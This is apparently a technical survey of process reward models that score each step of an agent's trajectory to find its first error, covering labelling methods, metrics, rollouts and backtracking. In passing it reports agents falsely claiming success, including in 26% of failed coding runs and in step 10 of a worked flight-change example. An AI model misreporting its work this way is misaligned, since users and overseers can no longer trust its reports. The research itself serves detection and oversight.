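# Process reward models for finding the first error in agent trajectories

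## Agent trajectories, step verifiers and retries

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of another model's work, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to the completed work. Researchers first built PRMs to check written solutions to mathematics problems, and later applied them to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, querying databases or operating a website. An agent may take dozens of actions on one task, and if it fails, a single score for the whole attempt doesn't show where the first error occurred. Scoring every step could locate that error, and the agent could then return to that step and try again.

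### Trajectories and steps

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, takes an action and reads what the environment returns. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the agent from the harness. The agent is the model that picks the next action, and the harness is the software that runs the tools, stores the memory and handles retries. The harness, not the model, determines whether an agent can return to an earlier point.

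A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence τ = (s₁, …, s_T), in which each step s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t) is one full turn of the loop, consisting of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. A prefix is a trajectory cut off after some step. The trajectories in their collection average 28 steps for repairs to real software and 33 for command-line tasks, and the longest reach 200.

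### A flight change in ten steps

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an airline's service agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The fare rule allows a date change for a fee, but a cancelled ticket loses all its value.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Profile with one reservation | right |
| 2 | Opens the reservation | Tuesday flight, with its fare rule | right |
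| 3 | Looks up Thursday flights | A flight with free seats | right |
| 4 | Searches for a notice waiving the change fee | Nothing | neutral |
| 5 | Misreads the fare rule: concludes that it must cancel first and will keep the fare as credit; saves this plan | "Note saved" | wrong |
| 6 | Cancels the Tuesday booking | "Cancellation confirmed" | wrong |
| 7 | Tries to book Thursday with the credit | Error: no credit on file | wrong |
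| 8 | Tries again with the old ticket number | Error: ticket void | wrong |
| 9 | Tries another Thursday flight with the credit | Error: no credit on file | wrong |
| 10 | Tells the customer that the flight is changed | Conversation closes | wrong |

The set-up resembles one in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents. Its airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but the booking interface does not check the rules. An agent that has misread the policy can therefore make a forbidden change without getting an error message. Steps 5 and 6 look correct for the same reason.

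The mistake in this log is at step 5, in reasoning that triggered no error message. Someone skimming would stop at step 7, where the first error message appears, but that step is reasonable given the agent's assumption that it holds a credit. Step 4 also achieved nothing, but it was worth trying and took only one turn. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) allows for such steps by labelling each step +1 (correct and useful), 0 (reasonable but with little effect) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). Every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. The last column of the table follows this scheme. A step label is a judgment of this kind on a single step, whether a person or a model supplies it.

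The first error is the earliest step judged wrong, here step 5. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter notion, the decisive error. A mistake is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps following correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest is the decisive error. Here, correcting step 5 would make the flight change succeed. Correcting step 6 would too, since the customer still holds a ticket at that point, but correcting step 7 would not, because the money is gone. The decisive error is thus also step 5, though in other trajectories the two can fall on different steps.

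### How one mistake spoils the steps after it

Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, roughly 11 to 14 times as high. Part of this increase may reflect hard tasks, which produce wrong steps in bunches whether or not one causes the next. But another of their results suggests that earlier mistakes also cause later ones. They had language models sort mistakes into new faults and consequences of earlier ones. Only 35% of faulty actions, which include invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were new. The rest, like steps 7 to 9 of the flight change, were consequences of earlier mistakes. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs.

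The delay between a mistake and its first visible sign can be long. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, but the first observable sign of failure typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first visible sign came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there. False reports like the one in step 10 are also common. Zhao and colleagues found that agents faked success in 26% of failed runs, mostly once the run could no longer be recovered.

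*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Faults occurred at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and symptoms appeared a median of 67% of the run later. A language model annotated these positions, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they agree in direction with the human-checked ones. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

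Automatic tools also blame steps that come after the real mistake, as a skimming reader might with step 7. When *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnostic system for coding agents, picked the wrong step, 81% of its guesses fell after the true one, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls the cause "downstream contamination". Later steps can show stronger signs of failure than the mistake itself because they inherit it. When that happens, a scorer that judges each step alone picks a step that is too late.

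### Continue, restart or backtrack

Suppose a supervisor, human or automatic, steps in after step 9. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the three ways to try again.

The agent can continue with feedback, keeping its whole history and the current environment and receiving a message about what is wrong. This adds little overhead and suffices where the damage is easy to repair, but a message cannot undo an action such as cancelling a ticket. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that the misleading material stays in the agent's context, where it may contradict the advice. One reason to get the feedback from a separate verifier is a widely cited finding, discussed by Chen and colleagues, that models correcting their own reasoning without an outside signal do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse.

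A restart discards the trajectory and begins the task again from its initial state. The new attempt can still use what the agent learned from earlier ones. Zhuang and colleagues put the experience of earlier attempts into the agent's context, much as an older method, Reflexion, has the agent write down lessons from a failure before it tries again. The drawback of restarting is that the agent has to redo steps 1 to 4, even though they were fine.

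Backtracking restores the state before a chosen step and continues from there. The harness must therefore save checkpoints as the agent works, each containing the agent's context and the state of the environment at that moment. If the agent is at step t and returns to step r, Yu and colleagues call k = t − r the depth of the rollback. A rollback with k = 0 leaves the environment unchanged and is the same as continuing with feedback, while a rollback to the very beginning is a restart. In the flight change, returning to just before step 7 would leave the agent with a misread rule and no ticket, while returning to just before step 2 would make it repeat three steps unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues aim for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, which here is the one just before step 5.

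A harness can only restore what it controls. AgentRewind reverts files in the agent's workspace, but Zhuang and colleagues say it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. The cancelled booking is stored in the airline's database, which a simulator can reset, but in a live service neither backtracking nor a restart will bring the booking back. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in a simulated company, where an agent had to question a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the account renamed. When an action is irreversible, a verifier is therefore most useful if it catches the error at step 5 before the agent takes step 6. Experiments are needed to measure how much backtracking gains over a restart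 when both are possible.

### What reward models take in and give out

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the task and a complete trajectory and returns one number, usually an estimated probability of success. A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step. Both are commonly called verifiers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained both kinds on mathematics. Their ORM learned to predict whether a solution was correct, which a program could usually determine by checking the final answer. Their PRM learned from human labels to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step was correct.

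For agents, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the PRM takes the history h_t and the current step and returns a reward r_t. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a variant in which the model maps each prefix to the probability that it contains an error. Neither method requires later steps. *GPRM* (2026) scores a step partly by whether later steps make reasonable use of it, so its scores are available only after those steps have been taken.

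People use step scores in three ways. One is to choose the next action while the agent is still working. At step 6, the harness could sample two candidates, "cancel the booking" and "change the date for a fee", score both against the same prefix and execute the one with the higher score. If the scorer needs the later steps, as GPRM does, the agent must first continue from each candidate to the end of the trajectory.

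Step scores can also rank finished attempts. In best-of-N selection, the agent produces N complete trajectories and the verifier keeps the one with the highest score. For the flight change, this requires a simulator, because the real ticket can be cancelled only once. To rank trajectories, a PRM has to combine each one's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, and *Rewarding the Scientific Process* names the sum and the mean as typical. Suppose that nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.05. The mean is still high, at 0.86, while the product is about 0.03. But the product also penalizes long trajectories that contain no bad step, since thirty steps at 0.95 multiply to only 0.21.

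The remaining use is to locate an error. *STRIDE* (2026), a method for correcting written reasoning, puts it in a formula:

t* = min { t : the verifier rejects step t }

The model then restarts from t*. If the verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, it needs a threshold. With a strict threshold, it may raise a false alarm at the harmless search in step 4, and with a lax one, it may accept steps 5 and 6 and stop only at step 7.

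### Measuring a verifier

Step accuracy is the share of all steps, pooled over all trajectories, on which the verifier agrees with the reference label:

step accuracy = matching step labels / all steps

Localization accuracy counts trajectories, and only an exact hit scores:

localization accuracy = trajectories in which the predicted error step is the labelled one / all trajectories scored

Step accuracy and localization accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a verifier labels every step of the flight change correctly except steps 5 and 6, which it wrongly passes as right. Its step accuracy is 80% (eight steps out of ten), but its localization accuracy on this trajectory is zero because it places the first error at step 7 instead of step 5. Some researchers therefore also report softer measures. Rahman and colleagues count predictions within one or three steps of the true first error, and average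 the distance in steps. Step 7 passes with a tolerance of three and fails with a tolerance of one. None of these measures shows whether a guess is early or late, which matters a good deal for backtracking. A guess one step early leads to one repeated search, while a guess one step late can leave the misreading in place.

Exact-match scores also depend on which trajectories are included. Rahman and colleagues compute them on failed trajectories only. Fan and colleagues also include error-free trajectories, and count them as matches when the verifier finds no error. If half of the trajectories are error-free, a verifier that never flags anything would score 50% under Fan and colleagues' method.

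Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a test on mathematical solutions, guard against this with an F1 score. Let a be the localization accuracy on faulty trajectories and b the share of error-free trajectories that the verifier correctly passes as clean. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a and b, which stays close to the lower of the two. The verifier that never flags anything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. A verifier with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 gets 0.55, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.65. The name can be confusing because F1 more often means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Rahman and colleagues use it in that sense for the simpler question of whether a run contains a mistake at all.

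### Four views on finding step 5

Researchers disagree about how to find the faulty step, and about whether to look for it. Those who follow Lightman and colleagues label each step right or wrong, train a PRM on the labels, and take the earliest step that it rejects. Others score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that chance from rollouts, in which the agent starts from a prefix of the trajectory and runs a new continuation to the end. Some researchers score only the whole trajectory, and focus on picking the best of several attempts instead of repairing one. Zhang and colleagues, among others, have a language model read the record of the finished run, so that it can judge step 5 knowing what happened at step 7.

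## The view that each step should be labelled right or wrong

Step 5 of the flight change is wrong because the fare rule contradicts the agent's conclusion. Anyone who has the rule and the first five steps can see this without knowing how the conversation ended. Researchers who treat error-finding as classification start from this observation. If a step's correctness depends only on the step and what came before it, a model can learn from labelled examples to judge whether a step is right.

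In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish judging whether a step is right from predicting whether the attempt will succeed. The prediction depends on which model continues from that step, because a strong model may reach the right answer after a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a right step. Whether the step itself is right doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

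Labelling each step right or wrong means a reward model can judge step 5 using only the trajectory up to that point, before the harness executes the cancellation in step 6. Step labels also make training easier. Lightman and colleagues point out that most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so a model learns little from being told only that an attempt failed.

### How people labelled PRM800K

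PRM800K, the best-known collection of such labels, dates from 2023 and contains about 800,000 human judgments of single steps, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labellers marked a step as neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, as positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and as negative otherwise. They knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one route. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The researchers also mixed control questions into the daily work to identify labellers whose quality had slipped.

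In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made no progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labellers stopped at the first negative step.

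Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to show the human labellers. They worked in ten rounds, retrained their PRM between rounds, and mostly picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Such a solution almost always contains at least one mistake that the PRM has missed, so labelling it provides new information for training. To estimate the benefit, they used a large PRM in place of the human labellers and found that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

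Labelling stopped at the first mistake for several reasons. Without an answer key, a labeller already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking it adds little work. Stopping there also kept the comparison with outcome scoring fair. For agents, the most important reason is that labels after the first mistake have no clear meaning. Two careful labellers could agree on every fact and still disagree about step 7 of the flight change, because that step makes sense only under the agent's false assumption. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, give this as their reason for ignoring everything after the first error.

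### The loss and the stopping rule

Training then works as follows. Let p_t be the probability that the model assigns to step t being correct, given the task and the steps up to t. Let y_t be the label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let m be the first wrong step, or the last step if there is no error. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for yes-or-no questions, averaged over the labelled steps:

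L = −(1/m) Σ_{t=1…m} [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

A mask removes the steps after m. On a new trajectory, the trained model rejects each step whose p_t falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, and reports the first rejected step.

The table applies both to the flight change, using invented scores. Step 4, the search that found no waiver, counts as right here because Lightman and colleagues treated neutral labels as positive.

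| Step | Label y | Score p | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 6–10 | masked | any | 0 |

The average over the five steps is 0.16. If the model had given step 5 a score of 0.90, that step's term would have been 2.30 and the average 0.55, so training heavily penalizes confident misses. The rule stops at step 5 with a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped it at step 4, which would have been a false alarm.

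The same scores also give a probability for each possible position of the first error. For step 5 to be the first error, steps 1 to 4 must be right and step 5 wrong:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.44

For step 4, the same calculation gives 0.27. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes the logarithm of this product as the usual objective for training a PRM on labelled first errors. This logarithm equals the masked loss with the sign reversed and without the factor 1/m. Training a model on step labels up to the first error therefore also trains it to predict where that error is.

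Because of the mask, the model never trains on a prefix that already contains a mistake. If it misses an error at step 5, its scores for steps 6 and 7 are extrapolations, since it has not seen that kind of history in training. This may do little harm in a short mathematical solution, but in agent runs one mistake often leads to others, so a verifier that misses the first error will have to score many such prefixes.

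### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The usual classifier is a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced by a small one that produces a score at the end of each step. It reads the whole trajectory in one pass, which takes little compute, but it can't write out its reasoning before scoring. A generative verifier can still write text. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative verifiers in two formats. The bare format lists a verdict for each step, while the reasoning format adds a justification before each verdict. At step 5 of the flight change, a reasoning verifier could note that the rule allows a date change for a fee and that a cancelled ticket loses its value before comparing this with the agent's plan.

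In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much written reasoning helps a verifier. Their verifier writes a rationale for each step, then writes and runs a short program to check it. The step's score is the probability that the next word is "Yes", given the rationale, the program and its result. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 23,000 examples and tested it on ProcessBench, the test on mathematical solutions. A version trained on the same data to answer without reasoning got an F1 of 60.0 out of 100. With reasoning and code it reached 75.2, and averaging eight independent judgments of each step raised this to 80.5. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, since a version trained on reasoning alone scored 78.8 with eight judgments.

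A verifier that reasons also needs fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had an existing reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept only the checks in which every verdict matched the human label. They trained a verifier called ThinkPRM on a thousand of these checks, which used about 8,000 step labels. It beat a classifier built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Filtering by step labels still mattered, because when the team required only a correct judgment of the final answer, they collected almost twice as many checks but trained a clearly worse verifier.

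ThinkPRM's checks include reasoning that a bare score leaves out. One solution included the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. ThinkPRM's output first cast doubt on this, then counted three faces lost and three gained, and labelled the step correct. An untrained model is a less reliable checker. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could shift its F1 by 3 to 4 points, and that it sometimes solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it reached its length limit.

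Generative verifiers are slower and cost more to run, and their scores cluster near 0 and 1, so adjusting the threshold has little effect. Once ThinkPRM has labelled one step wrong, it also becomes more likely to label the following steps wrong. This does little harm when looking for the first error, because the search ends at the first rejection, but it would distort a count of all the wrong steps.

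### Cheaper sources of labels

Human labels are expensive, so most later work replaces some or all of them. The simplest substitute is to have a strong language model judge each step. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from people, from a 72-billion-parameter judge, and from rollouts. In rollout labelling, a step counts as right if any continuation from it reaches the correct answer. The two middle columns below are for Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench.

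| Source of labels | Training solutions | First errors located | Clean solutions passed | F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |

The human labels did best with the least data. The comparison is imperfect, since PRM800K contains different solutions, many chosen because an earlier PRM had wrongly rated them highly. The judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, and the judge's labels worked clearly better. The PRM trained on the judge's labels rarely raises a false alarm but misses most errors. The ranking reverses when the three PRMs are used to pick the best of eight solutions, where only the final answer counts, but the differences are small.

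A judge's labels are more reliable for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that answer questions by searching documents, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge. The researchers checked 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. An audit with a stronger model measured agreement for each type of step using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. The reasoning score comes from only a tenth of the audited steps, and the judge had to decide whether the reasoning added useful new information, which is a vaguer question than whether it was correct. Still, the error in the flight change is in the agent's reasoning, the kind of step on which these labels agreed least.

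#### Keeping only what two sources agree on

A judge and a set of rollouts make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where their labels put the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 from training on human labels alone. Zhao and colleagues used a similar filter for their reasoning verifier and discarded about 51% of their data.

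The filter reduces the training data needed but not the labelling work, because both sources must label everything before their labels can be compared. Duan and colleagues estimate that the labels for the Qwen model took more than 17 billion generated tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The sources also agree most easily on obvious errors, so such a filter probably removes some of the subtle cases a verifier would learn most from.

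An agreement check can also add detail to existing labels. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, used a language model to sort the steps that human labellers had marked wrong in PRM800K into mathematical errors and inconsistencies with the question or earlier steps. They dropped any answer in which the model labelled such a step correct. Their PRM predicts the error type first, then whether the step is right or wrong. Trained on PRM800K alone, it reached an F1 of 65.2, 6.7 points above the best earlier model trained on the same data. In the flight change example, step 5 would be an inconsistency because it contradicts the fare rule the agent read in step 2.

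#### Labelling only the uncertain cases

Duan and colleagues reduce the amount of labelling by selecting only trajectories their PRM is uncertain about. The PRM has many small output layers on top of one shared model, and each layer gives a probability that a step is correct. If the average for a step is not close to 0 or 1, or if the probabilities differ too much, a strong judge labels the trajectory. Only steps up to the first predicted error count in this decision. In the table above, step 4 scores 0.70, so the flight change trajectory would go to the judge.

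On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched full labelling at half the cost. The researchers then scanned more than a million further solutions, kept the 60% on which the PRM was uncertain, and had the judge label those. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 75.0, for an estimated 6% of the Qwen model's labelling cost. The method misses errors when the PRM is confidently wrong, because if every output layer accepts step 5 with high confidence, the judge never receives that trajectory. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by using the wrong final answer as evidence that the PRM had missed an error, which requires a way to check outcomes.

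#### Planting errors and checking proofs

Another option is to insert an error deliberately. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) does this in chains of reasoning, using symbolic verification, in which a program checks each logical step. Researchers control the error's type, position and effect on later steps, so they don't have to search for the first error. For agents, they could rewrite step 5 of a successful flight change and let the run continue from there. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

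Formal proof checkers can label existing solutions as well. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check, and marks a step as wrong if the check fails there. Sometimes the check fails because of an error in the translation. In one case the mathematics was sound, but the Lean version named a library theorem in a form the checker did not accept, so the system recorded a misapplied theorem.

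*LeanPRM* also shows that the position of the first error depends on the labelling rule. Its labels mark the first step that lacks sufficient justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in training, the verifier flagged a step earlier than the reference on 158, 236 and 379 solutions. The researchers suspect that the difference in rules explains most of this, but had not tested it directly. If they are right, the verifier followed the benchmark's rule less closely as it got better at applying its own.

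#### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels or answer keys. They take a solution and a guess about where its first error is, write a plus sign after each step before that point and a minus sign after the suspected step, and give the marked text to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each sign, and the guess counts as plausible if the sum of the log probabilities is high. For the flight change, the guess "step 5" would produce four plus signs followed by a minus.

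Scoring one solution at a time in this way is not very reliable, so the method puts several marked solutions into one text, where the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. But the score could then become very high when all the solutions had their errors marked at the same position, wherever the real errors were. The researchers added a correction for this, then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to pick positions with a high joint score.

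The resulting PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same base model when it scored solutions one by one. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels. However, the method's only source of information about right and wrong is the base model, so if that model consistently treats a certain kind of mistake as plausible, as the agent did with the fare rule, the method cannot correct it.

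### What changes for agents

Nearly all of these results come from mathematics, where a step is text and everything needed to judge it is written down. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* tested three strong mathematical PRMs on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Choosing among up to 16 attempts per task, none of the three picked better answers than a simple majority vote.

The PRMs failed in two ways. First, they penalised useful exploration. When an agent guessed a column name, learned the real one from the error message and carried on, the PRMs often scored the guess as a fatal mistake. Second, they missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one run, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image. The program had finished without an error, but the zone wasn't in the image, and the PRM marked the step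 as correct.

The researchers' own verifier, DataPRM, changes both the labels and how steps are checked. A step gets 1 if it is sound and advances the solution, 0.5 if it contains a small error that produces useful feedback, and 0 if a basic flaw leads the run into a dead end. Before scoring a step, DataPRM can run code in the agent's environment and query tools that read documents and images. A verifier with such access to the airline's system could open the fare rule at step 5 instead of relying on the agent's summary of it.

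To build the training data, the researchers collected data-analysis files from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model write questions about them. An agent tried each question four times, and they kept only the questions on which its answers differed. One model first went through the steps and described the errors. Human experts then checked the resulting error categories, which became worked examples in the instructions for a second model that assigned the final labels. This produced a little over 7,000 training instances. In 100 spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels.

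An accuracy of 86% is good for a single step but less impressive for locating an error. To place a first error at step 5, all five labels up to that point must be right. If each label has an independent 86% chance of being right, all five are right only 47% of the time. Real labelling mistakes are not independent, so this figure is a rough guide, but the labelled position is still less reliable when the first error comes later.

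On DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions, using the 4-billion-parameter DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts gave 40.9% correct answers, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 29.1% for a 72-billion-parameter mathematical PRM. On ScienceAgentBench it scored 25.6% against 23.1% for majority voting, a difference of two tasks out of 78. Adding its scores to the reward in reinforcement learning also produced a better agent than outcome rewards alone. A version that neither ran code in the environment nor used the three-valued labels scored 38.9% on DABStep. Running code raised this to 39.8%, and adding the labels raised it to 40.9%. These figures measure how well DataPRM selects attempts or trains agents, not how often it finds the first error.

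*Rewarding the Scientific Process* compares three ways of discarding doubtful training trajectories. One improved the choice among four attempts, but with 16 attempts the unfiltered data worked better than all three. The researchers think the filters removed useful variety. None of the filters compared judge labels with rollouts, so the result doesn't contradict the Qwen team's, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works in mathematics will also work for agents.

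The three-valued labels also change when a harness should stop a run. It should wait for a 0, because stopping at the first step below 1 would interrupt every harmless guess at a column name. But a 0 means that the run can no longer recover, which is partly a prediction. After step 5 of the flight change, the customer still has a ticket, and the agent could reread the rule before it cancels anything. A labeller who asks whether the step is correct will mark step 5 as wrong, but one who asks whether the run can still recover has to guess what the agent will do next, and might not give a 0 until step 6, when the ticket is already gone.

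## The view that a step is worth the change it makes to the chance of success

Some researchers think an agent's step should be labeled by how much it changes the predicted chance of success, not as right or wrong. On this view, step 5 of the flight change is bad because it lowers the customer's chance of flying on Thursday, and its faulty reasoning matters only through that effect.

This view has some merit for agents. An agent that guesses a column name wrong may lose only one turn, while a defensible action can use up its last chance to finish. A task often has several good routes, and a labeller who knows only one may score steps on the others too low. Estimating the chance of success also doesn't require an expert to judge each step, as long as a program can check the outcome.

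Let V_t be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the prefix that ends after step t. The worth of step t is then

Δ_t = V_t − V_{t−1}

Nobody can read V_t off the record, so researchers estimate it from rollouts.

### How rollouts become labels

The method comes from mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step, had a language model finish it N times, and compared the final answers with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

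hard label = 1 if at least one of the N continuations is correct, otherwise 0

soft label = correct continuations / N

Math-Shepherd used eight continuations per step on about 440,000 solutions and trained its PRM on hard labels, which mark a step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. In a manual check of 160 steps, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Adding more continuations made the hard labels worse, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Soft labels, which record the fraction of continuations that succeed, moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

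Suppose now that a simulator can restore the flight change after any step, and that the agent runs eight rollouts from each prefix.

| Prefix ends after | Successes | Soft label | Hard label | Change Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 | |
| Step 5 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Step 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

In the one success after step 5, the agent reread the fare rule before cancelling anything. That one success is enough for step 5 to count as correct under the hard label, so the first error appears to be step 6. The soft labels fall most at step 5. They also distinguish between steps that a right-or-wrong scheme treats alike. Steps 7 to 10 all have Δ = 0 because the chance of success is already zero after the cancellation.

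*Math-Shepherd* found little difference between PRMs trained on soft labels and those trained on hard labels. But in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard ones.

### Eight rollouts are few, and already expensive

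The standard error of a success rate p estimated from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.17 for 5 successes in 8 rollouts and 0.12 for 1 in 8. The standard error of the difference is √(0.17² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.21, so the fall at step 5 is 0.50 ± 0.21, with a rough 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.91. The fall of 0.125 at step 6 could easily be due to chance. Even 0 successes in 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail every rollout in about one set of eight in 17.

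Harmless steps have the same problem. If the true chance of success is 0.6 both before and after a step, two sets of eight rollouts will show a drop of 0.50 or more about 3.5% of the time. That is tolerable for one step, but a false drop becomes more likely over a long trajectory. Cutting the error in the estimate at step 5 from 0.21 to 0.05 would take about 138 rollouts per prefix.

Each rollout has to run to the end of the task. If rollouts last as long as the rest of the original run, those from the prefix after step 1 take nine steps each, those after step 2 take eight, and so on:

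8 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 360 agent steps

Labelling a trajectory of T steps with k rollouts from each step takes kT(T − 1)/2 additional steps, so the total grows with the square of the length. With eight rollouts, a ten-step trajectory needs 360 steps. The software repair trajectories collected by Rahman and colleagues average 28 steps, and one of that length would need 3,024. Their longest, at 200 steps, would need 159,200. In mathematics a rollout only requires generating more text, but here the harness must also restore the environment every time, which real services often don't allow.

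### Binary search, and why recovery breaks it

Luo and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for rollout labels with OmegaPRM, a method that looks only for the first error. It cuts a faulty solution in the middle and runs rollouts from there. If any rollout succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all fail, the search moves to the first half. With k rollouts per tested step, repeating this on a solution of M steps takes on the order of k log M rollouts, while testing every step takes kM. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts and searches them for errors in turn. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

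In the flight change example, the search would test the prefix after step 5, then those after steps 7 and 6, using 96 agent steps instead of 360. But one of the eight rollouts in the first test succeeds, so the search rules out steps 1 to 5 and ends at step 6. It would find step 5 only if all eight rollouts failed, which happens about 34% of the time if the true chance of success after step 5 is 1 in 8.

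Luo and colleagues state that binary search assumes rollouts give no false positives or negatives. At least one rollout must succeed from every prefix before the first error, and none may succeed from any prefix after it. Agents that correct their mistakes can violate this assumption, because their chance of success can cross a threshold several times and binary search needs it to cross only once. Take a twelve-step run in which the chance of success starts at 0.6, drops to 0.1 at step 4, returns to 0.6 at step 7 when the agent corrects itself, and falls to zero at step 10. The search starts with eight rollouts from the end of step 6, which all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If they all fail, the search moves left and never examines step 10, where the agent lost the task. If any succeeds, the search moves right and never examines step 4.

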